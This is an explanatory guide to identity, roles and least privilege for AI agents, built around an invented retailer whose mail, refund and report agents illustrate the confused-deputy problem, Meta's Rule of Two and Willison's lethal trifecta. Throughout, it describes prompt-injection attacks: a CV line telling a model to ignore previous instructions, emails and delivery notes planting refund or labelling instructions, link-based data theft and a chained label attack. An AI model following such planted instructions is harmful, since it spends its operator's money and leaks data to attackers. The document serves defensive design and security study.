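# Identity, roles and least privilege for AI agents

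## What an agent's identity and role are, and why they matter for safety

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, together with the software that carries out those calls. A tool is a function such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "agent" has no settled definition. Its working definition, a system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of external tools, is close to the one used here.

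Agents act on other computer systems, and those systems need to recognise each agent and decide what it may do. For employees and ordinary programs, companies handle this through identity and access management (IAM). Each person or program has an identity with permissions attached, and a system checks both when it receives a request. Companies increasingly give each agent its own identity and permissions, partly for safety. Agents read text from unvetted people and sometimes follow instructions in it, and an agent's permissions then determine how much harm can result.

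### From a model's output to an action

A language model outputs text. On its own it cannot open a file or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to call them. Add the system at the far end, and one turn of the loop runs like this:

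1. The software sends the model the task and a list of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a structured request that contains a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The software runs the tool. If the tool reaches another system, such as a database, the software presents a credential there: a key, a password or a signed token.
4. The database (or whatever the target is) checks the credential and either performs the operation or refuses.
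5. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which requests another tool or finishes.

For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code and the developer's software doesn't, but the model's part stays the same.

With this design, the model needs no access of its own because the credential belongs to the software that executes the call. An operator can therefore widen or narrow an agent's access without retraining or re-prompting the model. A drawback is that whatever a tool returns, such as an email, a web page or a table row, enters the same conversation as the operator's instructions.

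### Three agents at an invented retailer

The following example is invented. A retailer runs three agents, each with one job and its own short list of permissions.

| Agent | Work | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads customer emails and labels tickets | tickets:read, tickets:label |
| Refund | Reads orders and issues refunds of up to 200 euros | orders:read, refunds:create |
| Report | Reads sales tables and posts a weekly internal summary | sales:read, channel:post |

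Each permission pairs a kind of data with an operation on it, and the names are made up. The Mail agent's whole job is to read what strangers write, and the Refund agent is the only one that can spend money.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

An access system makes two separate checks on every request. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any person, program or agent that the system can recognise and grant permissions to. The paper also calls it "the unit of accountability", so if the retailer's three agents shared one login, a single principal would be accountable for the actions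 of all three.

Cloud platforms usually grant permissions to a program through a role. *IAM roles*, from the Amazon Web Services documentation, describes a role as an identity that has specific permissions but belongs to no single person and has no password or permanent key. A program takes on the role when necessary and receives temporary credentials. A role needs two policies, which are documents that set out what the system should allow or deny. The trust policy lists the principals that may take on the role, and the permissions policy lists the actions and resources that the role covers.

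Suppose the retailer runs Report under such a role. The trust policy names one principal, the service that runs Report, so neither Mail nor an employee can take on the role. The permissions policy allows sales:read and channel:post. When the weekly job starts, the service requests the role, and AWS checks the trust policy and issues credentials that expire after a set time, at most twelve hours. The software around the model then uses those credentials to read the sales tables. When requesting the role, the service can also attach a session policy to get credentials with fewer permissions than the role allows.

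Now suppose the model mistakenly requests the deletion of a sales table. The software presents the same valid credentials, so authentication succeeds, but authorisation fails because no policy allows deletion. AWS's *How IAM works* states that the system denies every request by default, that an explicit allow overrides this default, and that an explicit deny in any policy overrides every allow. Some policies only limit permissions and cannot grant them. If an administrator has put a permissions boundary on the role, for instance, the boundary must also allow the action.

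The same AWS page lists the information available to the system when it decides whether to allow a request: the action, the resource, the principal and its policies, some data about the resource, and some about the environment, such as the network address and the time. The main weakness of access control for agents comes from what is missing from this list.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its work needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The usual citation is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists least privilege among eight design principles introduced in the 1975 paper. Another is complete mediation, which requires checking every access, not just the first.

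Saltzer had stated the idea by name in print a little earlier, in *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, an August 1973 draft about the time-sharing system at MIT. He wrote that every program and every privileged user should "operate using the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". He reasoned that accidents would then do less damage, and that investigators would have fewer programs to audit when someone misused a privilege. The point about accidents applies directly to agents, since an agent can misread an honest request and do the wrong thing even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

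Agent security researchers have mostly kept the old principles. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, bases its advice on least privilege, complete mediation and defence in depth, which means layering protections so that one failure is not decisive. Least privilege is harder to apply when the task keeps changing. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and anyone can check that list against the code. A general-purpose agent gets its task in a sentence at the time of use. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the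 user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then the conversation contains text from the issue page, which an outsider may have written, so that text is a poor basis for deciding what the agent should be allowed to do next.

The fictional retailer avoids most of these problems because each agent does one job that its owner can describe in advance. The mail agent never needs to issue refunds, so its role omits the refunds:create permission. Limiting a role this way is much harder for an assistant with access to an employee's entire account.

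### The confused deputy

Least privilege removes permissions that a program does not need. It helps less when somebody abuses a permission that the program does need. The standard account of that problem is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that turns source code into something the machine can run) in a system directory. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging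 output overwrote the billing records.

Every check in the story worked as its designers intended, and Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write any output file in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy thinks the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence on its home directory, and could not indicate which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

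Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, so they could not direct output to the billing records unless they held a capability for them. Mainstream systems largely kept permission lists, and the problem persists. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it as a security issue in which an entity without permission for an action can coerce a more privileged entity into performing it.

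### Prompt injection

Untrusted input is any text an agent reads that someone the operator doesn't trust could have written or altered. Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted input contains instructions that the agent then follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the name to 2022. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

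The CV case is an indirect injection. The Frontier Model Forum calls an injection direct when a user types the malicious text into the system, and indirect when the agent retrieves it from a web page, a document or a tool's output. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for an agent like Mail because an attacker only has to send an email, and needs no account at the retailer or access to its systems.

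The comparison with SQL injection in the post's title explains why nobody has fixed this. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a query into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which puts the visitor's text in a slot that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no equivalent slot. It receives the operator's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to the operator, marking outside text as data, or running a detector over it. David C thinks there is a good chance that none of these measures will ever fix the problem the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

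Partial success counts for less in security than it would elsewhere. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model acting as gatekeeper correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They also note that agents can't simply ignore every instruction in retrieved text, because they need some of them. A tool's documentation, for example, tells the agent how to use the tool. Similarly, an agent summarising one GitLab issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly decide to cover both. Whether a change of plan is helpful or a hijacking depends on where the suggestion came from and how far the change goes, but the origin of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the conversation.

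At the invented retailer, a customer who wants to bury complaints about a fraudulent listing sends an email that instructs any automated system to label every ticket mentioning the product as resolved. Mail reads the email, the model outputs the corresponding requests, and the software executes them with Mail's credentials. The ticket system receives a known principal, an action the role allows (tickets:label), a list of tickets, a network address and a time of day. These are all in order, but none of the fields shows who wrote the instruction that Mail followed.

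Mail has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. Mail carries the retailer's authority, a customer supplies the purpose, and the access check tests only the authority. Saltzer recognized in 1973 that checking every access requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Modern access systems do that well, but it is no longer enough for an agent, because the request comes from Mail while the instruction behind it comes from a stranger.

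In one respect, the agent is harder to protect than the compiler. Hardy knew exactly which two authorities had become mixed, and capabilities let him keep them separate. A model works from a single run of text and cannot reliably tie each request to the party behind it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. David C also suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

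### What a role can limit

An access role is one of those outside safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a prompt injection that does little in a tightly isolated agent with narrow permissions could leak data or change systems if the same agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. For the worst case, David C advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. On that assumption, the permissions policy also lists what a successful attacker would be able to access.

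If the retailer had built one agent with all six permissions, a single hostile email could trigger a refund, or make the agent read the sales tables and post the figures in the internal channel. With three roles, if an email gets Mail to request a refund, the payment system refuses because Mail's role lacks refunds:create. This protection works even if the model doesn't notice the attack. The combination of permissions matters as well as the number, which is the idea behind Meta's Rule of Two for agents. However, the Forum warns that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful, and three agents are more work to run than one.

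A role does not prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it grants. Mail can still mislabel tickets, because labelling tickets is its job, and Refund can still pay out money. A delivery note that a customer typed into an order record is untrusted input, and an instruction hidden there could lead Refund to issue 190 euros to someone who is owed nothing. The 200-euro ceiling limits the loss on each refund but not the number of refunds. Tighter wording of the policy would not help Refund tell a good instruction from a bad one, because a refund that a support manager asked for and one that a fraudster planted in a delivery note arrive as the same request from the same role, and the role permits both.

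## Decide what untrusted input may trigger

Before writing any policy, the retailer has to decide which actions a stranger's text may cause. This comes first because it determines which permissions can share a role. If a customer's email must never cause a payment, the permissions to read emails and to issue refunds belong in different roles. The designer also has to check whether one agent can trigger another, because separate roles do little good if Mail, which lacks `refunds:create`, can start a refund through an agent that has it.

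### Three ways to state the limit

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the simplest version in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to read the private data and send it out. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

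One of Willison's examples, a connector between agents and the code-hosting site GitHub, supplied all three capabilities by itself. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed that code. He also counts loading an image or offering the user a link as external communication, because the web address can contain stolen text.

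The trifecta covers theft of data and nothing else. A fraudster who wants a refund doesn't need any data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cases like this. Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
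- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that outlasts the conversation, such as a file, a customer record or an account balance. Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or by running it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. The developer can also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

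Meta counts properties per session because a new session starts with an empty context window, without any instructions from the old one. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outside connection before gaining access to them. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

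*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. For a designer, that covers any action that changes data, spends money, discloses information or is hard to undo. The paper applies the same standard to the agent's output, which should not leak data through an embedded link or manipulate another agent that reads it later.

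Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle limits what untrusted text can trigger, whereas Willison and Meta count an agent's capabilities. Under this principle, an agent may keep a powerful tool if untrusted text cannot influence its use, for instance if the agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything. Removing private data is not enough if a stranger's text can still trigger something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they recommend building agents that do less.

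The Refund agent reads private order records, which include delivery notes typed by customers, but it has no tool for sending messages. It therefore has only two of Willison's three capabilities and passes his test. It fails Meta's test because issuing a refund changes state. It also fails the design-patterns test because a delivery note could trigger a payment, and it would fail even if the order records contained nothing private. The trifecta is a good quick check for leaks, but a company whose agents can spend money or edit records needs one of the broader rules.

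### Mistakes that need no attacker

AWS gives a more general reason to be sparing with permissions, in guidance on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. Its rule is to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, whatever the designer intended. AWS lists four causes:

- **Hallucination.** An agent with the job of clearing out temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it.
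- **Prompt injection.** Hostile text directs an agent that should only query a database to write to it or delete from it.
- **Logic error.** An agent looking for savings on storage wrongly concludes that nobody uses some busy production data, and deletes it.
- **A poisoned tool.** Someone has tampered with an MCP server or a software library behind it, and the tool copies sensitive data to the attacker using the agent's credentials.

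Least privilege also limits the damage from hallucinations and logic errors, the accidents that Saltzer had in mind, so the case for it doesn't depend on how well models resist injection. Refund could misread a 19-euro order as 190 euros, and its 200-euro ceiling would let the payment through. A poisoned tool can also misuse the credentials without the model following any instruction.

AWS advises designers to ask how much damage an agent could do outside its work. Designers usually ask instead what the agent needs to do that work. A common mistake is to reuse a human's role for the agent. A developer's administrator role may include every operation on stored files because the developer recognises production data and knows when to stop. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement.

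The AWS rule helps a designer decide how broad each permission should be, but it is less useful for spotting dangerous combinations. Permission to read sales tables and permission to post on a public website may each be acceptable, but dangerous when one agent has both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as harm from a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone. Designers can use the trifecta and the Rule of Two to catch some of these combinations before anyone grants the permissions.

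### How often injection succeeds

Restrictions on untrusted input are needed because filters do not reliably stop injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, some against injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But defence papers commonly tested against fixed sets of known attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else.

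The team therefore used attackers that adapt. In their search method, a language model proposes variations on a hostile text, the system scores how well each works, and the better ones are varied again in the next round. They also tried reinforcement learning and gradient-based methods, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. They included spotlighting, which uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. The search also beat three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth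 71% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

One of the successful texts told a calendar assistant that company policy required it to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. That reads like an ordinary, slightly silly office rule, so a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of honest messages.

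In this year-old study, Nasr and colleagues tested only whether a determined attacker with plenty of computing power could get through, and did not measure how hard it was. In the detector tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the retailer could not see. The team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A large public competition gives a better idea of how often individual attempts succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

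The best evidence against the premise is Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. Resistance to prompt injection has therefore improved since the 2025 results.

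Still, the true failure rate could be above zero despite zero successes in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, a rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Results also vary greatly with the setting. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a 17.8% success rate for single attempts when the model operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat also reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and 2.09% with additional safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attack comes directly through chat and higher ones when it arrives through tools and outside content. Mail reads emails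 through a tool, so the chat figure would be the wrong one for the retailer to use.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of this table applies that formula to the single-attempt rates. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

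| Model and setting | One attempt | Measured over repeated attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |

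The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. They do show that the formula overstates the risk, probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly. But persistence clearly helps the attacker, since a hundred attempts raised the chance of success from 4.7% to 63%.

For the invented retailer, we can take Opus 5's 2.0% as the chance that one skilled attacker gets through in fifteen attempts. If fifty such attackers try over a year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If they all face the same strengths and weaknesses, it could be as low as 2%. The retailer has no good way to tell where in that range its risk falls. A successful attack can also be reused. A fraudster who finds a delivery note that makes Refund pay 190 euros can put the same note on a hundred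 orders and collect 19,000 euros, unless somebody notices first.

Perhaps few companies face fifty skilled attackers today. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Sophos security executive McKerchar says the most prominent cases are still research demonstrations. He also cites an April 2026 Google study that found malicious injection attempts on public web pages rose 32% in about three months. The retailer can control what a successful attempt can do, even though it can't control how many attempts it receives.

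Willison says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, and Schneier thinks preventing injection is impossible in general, even though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A 2% attack success rate is a good reason to choose one model over another and may be acceptable for an agent that sorts mail, but it doesn't justify letting the text of a delivery note determine who gets paid.

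### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison liked the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft. But Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input combined with the ability to change state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this pair can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data or sensitive systems. He noted that adding an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

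Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it leaves less choice among the three properties than the name "Rule of Two" suggests. On this reading, nearly every agent that does real work in a company has property B, and any agent that acts on what it finds also has C. The only choice left is whether such an agent may read untrusted text without supervision, which brings the rule close to the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

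It is also unclear what counts as state. The mbgsec blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether the term includes the agent's internal state, which matters for agents whose memory persists between sessions. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every time the agent starts. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note about it, and follow that note on Tuesday in a session with access to internal systems. Neither session would have all three properties. A designer who counts properties by session should treat writing to memory as a change of state, and the saved note as untrusted input when the agent reads it again.

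McKerchar makes a more practical complaint, that the rule forbids the agents people most want, which combine reading their data, understanding outside information and taking action. He has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Like David C, he would rather assume the model is compromised and put the controls outside it.

Meta answers by allowing an agent with all three properties to run under supervision, where a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. That check could be an ordinary program that compares a refund with the payment record. Meta concedes that some valuable uses will fit the rule badly, such as background processes in which stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own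 mistakes or excessive privileges.

In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum took a more selective position, describing a ban on combining all three properties as one proposed mitigation that may be beneficial for higher-risk uses. It tells deployers to weigh the security against the loss of usability. Developers can add classifiers that flag likely attacks, but the Forum advises against relying on detection alone and still sees value in fixed limits on tools and actions that no text in the agent's context can override.

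However, the Forum takes its three properties from Willison, so its version of the ban covers external communication but not changes of state. An agent that could delete a company's records on a stranger's instruction would pass this test if it couldn't send anything outside the company. The Forum's flexibility makes sense for an assistant that summarises documents, but Meta's wording is the better starting point for agents like the retailer's, whose main risks are wrong payments and altered records.

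### What a stranger may cause at the retailer

To apply this to the invented retailer, the designer lists the text outsiders can write into each agent's context and the consequential actions that agent can take.

| Agent | Text that outsiders may have written | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Customer emails | Labelling tickets |
| Refund | Delivery notes in order records | Issuing refunds |
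| Report | Product titles, if outside sellers supply them | Posting in the internal channel |

Refund has all three of Meta's properties. It rarely needs a delivery note to work out whether the retailer owes a customer money, so the retailer can stop delivery notes from triggering any action. The order tool would return the price, payment status and return status, and leave out anything a customer typed. If a dispute depends on the delivery note, an employee can handle it.

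Report can leak data even though it posts only inside the company. An outside seller could hide an instruction in a product title, telling Report to put a link in the weekly summary with sales figures in the web address. An employee who clicks the link sends those figures to the seller. The retailer can let product titles appear in the summary and have ordinary software remove every link before posting. A hostile title could still make the summary misleading, which is a smaller problem but matters if managers act on it.

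Mail is the hardest case, because its only action seems too minor to worry about. A label changes a record in a live system, so applying one is a change of state. Its cost depends on what other software does with it. Imagine that the ticket system starts Refund whenever a ticket receives the label "refund due", and passes along the order number. A fraudulent refund could then go like this:

1. A customer who is owed nothing sends an email with a hidden instruction to label the ticket "refund due".
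2. Mail follows the instruction, using a permission it legitimately holds.
3. The ticket system sees the label and starts Refund with the order number.
4. Refund takes the label as proof that someone has approved the claim, and pays.

Mail never holds refunds:create, Refund never reads the email, and every access check passes. Removing the delivery notes from Refund's context doesn't help, because the attacker now influences Refund through a label in the company's own ticket system, which Refund's owner would probably trust. McKerchar describes this route in general terms, as an injection that passes from one agent to another through a database or other shared state. The label deserves no more trust than the email, because Mail chose it after reading what a stranger wrote.

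A strict reading of the Rule of Two would require an employee to approve every label, which would save little work over sorting the mail by hand. The retailer can instead limit what each label triggers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who fools that model can achieve no more than a real invoice would. By the same test, a label that means "refund requested" gives an attacker nothing new, because any customer can ask for a refund by email, whereas a label that means "refund due" would let the attacker decide that a refund is owed.

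The retailer therefore decides that an email may trigger one label, on its own ticket, and that a label may open a refund case but never settle one. Refund has to confirm from the order record that the customer is owed money. This also rules out giving Refund the tickets:read permission so that it can see what the customer is complaining about, because that would expose the one agent that can pay out money to customer emails.

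## Give each agent its own identity and role

The retailer has decided that a customer's email must never cause a payment. An access system can enforce that decision only if Mail and Refund are different principals with different permissions. If both agents share a role, the payment system receives the same credentials from each and must treat their requests alike.

One role per agent means that no other agent or person uses the agent's identity, and that its role holds only the permissions it needs for its own work. Other agents must also be unable to get its credentials. Any process on a Google Cloud virtual machine can obtain the machine's identity token, according to Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*. Two agents on that machine can therefore use the same identity, even if a directory lists them separately.

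### What separate roles buy

Suppose fifty tickets get the wrong label overnight. If each agent has its own role, the retailer can see in the ticket system's records that Mail applied the labels, and can disable Mail's role while Refund and Report keep working. If the agents share a role, the retailer can tell only that one of the three was responsible, and disabling the role stops them all. In a July 2026 post, Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes it slow to revoke access.

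A shared role also gives each agent the other agents' permissions. Each of the retailer's three agents needs two permissions, with no overlap, so separate roles make 3 × 2 = 6 grants of a permission to an agent. A shared role must contain all six permissions, so it makes 3 × 6 = 18 grants, twelve more than the agents need. One of the extra grants gives Mail `refunds:create`, so an attacker who injects instructions into an email can use six permissions through Mail instead of two, including the one that pays out money.

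The excess grows quickly with the number of agents. If n agents each need k permissions and none overlap, separate roles give nk agent-permission pairs and a shared role gives n²k. For ten agents with five permissions each, that is 50 pairs versus 500. Permissions that every agent needs, such as writing logs, add the same amount to both totals, so granting them to all agents does little harm. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* suggests granting common permissions to all agents in a project and sensitive ones, such as access to data, to individual agents.

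An injected email could reach at most six permissions. Mail's software offers the model only ticket tools, so the model can't call a refund tool. The extra permissions become dangerous if Mail also has a general tool, such as one that runs code, or if someone has tampered with a library that Mail's software loads. The tool list and the role limit Mail separately, and sharing the role weakens the second limit.

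Separate identities alone don't prevent pooling. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* distinguishes between separating identities and separating permissions for agents and humans, and the distinction applies equally between agents. If the retailer created three roles and put all six permissions in each, it could trace actions and disable one agent at a time, but there would still be 18 agent-permission pairs. This can happen unintentionally. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an AWS toolkit for deploying agents automatically created roles with broad privileges across the whole account.

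Pooled permissions are also hard to separate later. Hirschberg (2026), in *Why Editing IAM Policies Won’t Fix Your AI Agent Identity Problem*, describes an engineer who puts a new agent under an existing role because it takes thirty seconds, while creating a new role takes thirty minutes and a code review. Six months later, an audit finds that the role grants more than fifty actions and the agent uses four. The team starts removing the rest, finds that an analytics agent under the same role needs three of them, and gives up. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells monitoring for this kind of system, and he gives no figures for how often this happens. But the story is plausible, because nobody can safely shrink a shared role without knowing what every agent under it does.

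### What counts as one agent

"One role per agent" leaves open what counts as an agent. Mail is a type of agent, and on a busy day the retailer might run five copies of it that handle 200 sessions and label 4,000 emails. The retailer could give one identity to the type, or a separate identity to each copy, each session or each labeling task, so Mail could have one identity or several thousand.

Microsoft's planning guide recommends one identity per "logical agent", so agents with distinct responsibilities get separate identities, but copies of the same code share one. Another Microsoft page somewhat confusingly recommends a unique identity "per agent instance". "Instance" there seems to mean an agent created from a shared template, since the page also warns against sharing identities between different agents.

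AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* divides identity into four layers, so that a company can set different limits on the agent's role and on a single operation. The last column of this table applies the layers to the invented Refund agent.

| Layer | What it identifies | Constraint that belongs there | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's entry in a directory | Which stored credentials it may fetch | "prod-refund-agent" |
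| Service | The IAM role under which the agent runs | Broad limits on what it can do | orders:read, refunds:create |
| Transaction | One call, with its own temporary credentials | Limits for a single operation | Only the order in the current case |
| User | The person the agent is acting for, if any | Limits on what that person may access | Nobody, when a ticket label opens the case |

AWS assigns constraints only to the service, transaction and user layers. The constraint in the agent row comes from AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, which explains that companies can use an agent's identity to control its access to credentials for outside services. The user layer relies on tokens that name both the agent and the user.

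Under this scheme, the five copies of Mail share one directory entry and one role. Each copy takes on the role separately and receives its own temporary credentials. The software can also request narrower credentials for each email.

AWS recommends a dedicated role for each agent type, while Microsoft's July 2026 post recommends keeping the identity stable and making the entitlements temporary. The two are compatible, because an AWS role is also stable and its credentials expire, with AWS recommending a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. They differ mainly in the permissions the agent starts with. With AWS session policies, the role covers the agent's whole job and the policy removes what the current task doesn't need. Under Microsoft's approach, the agent starts with a minimal role and gets more permissions only while a workflow needs them. AWS also recommends such just-in-time access for operations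 that need elevated permissions.

Starting with a minimal role is safer when somebody makes a mistake. If the software doesn't attach the session policy that narrows a broader role, the agent runs with too many permissions and probably nobody notices. If it doesn't request an extra entitlement for a minimal role, the job fails and somebody investigates. The agent must not be able to approve its own requests, or an injected instruction could make it request and approve extra permissions. This approach suits rare operations better than routine ones. The refund agent issues refunds all day, so a temporary permission to issue them would be active most of the time.

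### Setting up the identity

The first few steps are administrative:

1. List the agents. Microsoft's July post recommends doing this within 30 to 90 days and before expanding any deployment. On AWS, the list can start from the account's directory of agent identities. AWS's *Understanding the agent identity directory* gives a command that shows each identity's name, when it was created and whether a service or a person created it. The directory won't show an agent that a developer runs on a laptop with a personal key, so someone also has to ask the teams.
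2. Name an owner. Microsoft distinguishes between a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose, and an owner, who looks after it technically. According to Microsoft, sponsors decide whether to renew or remove an agent, and judge during an incident whether its behaviour is expected. They can disable it but can't change its settings. At the retailer, the head of customer support could sponsor Refund and an engineer could own it.
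3. Write down the purpose. Refund's could be: "Checks refund cases against the order record and pays up to 200 euros where the record supports the claim. Never reads customer emails." A reviewer can then compare any request for new permissions with this statement. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a read-only role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant something much broader than it needs.
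4. Name and tag the role. AWS suggests names of the form `agent-role-refund`, with one tag that marks the role as belonging to an agent and another for the agent's name. Tags alone are not enough, because AWS's logs leave them out of many events. Microsoft has a similar gap in its Graph activity logs, which record agent identities as ordinary applications.

The next step is the trust policy, which limits who can take on the role. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* provides a sample policy for AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents. The policy lets only the AgentCore service take on the role, and only for requests from the company's own account and region. But its last condition ends in a wildcard that matches every AgentCore resource there, so the policy doesn't tie the role to one agent. Someone with permission to assign roles could deploy a second agent under Refund's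 role.

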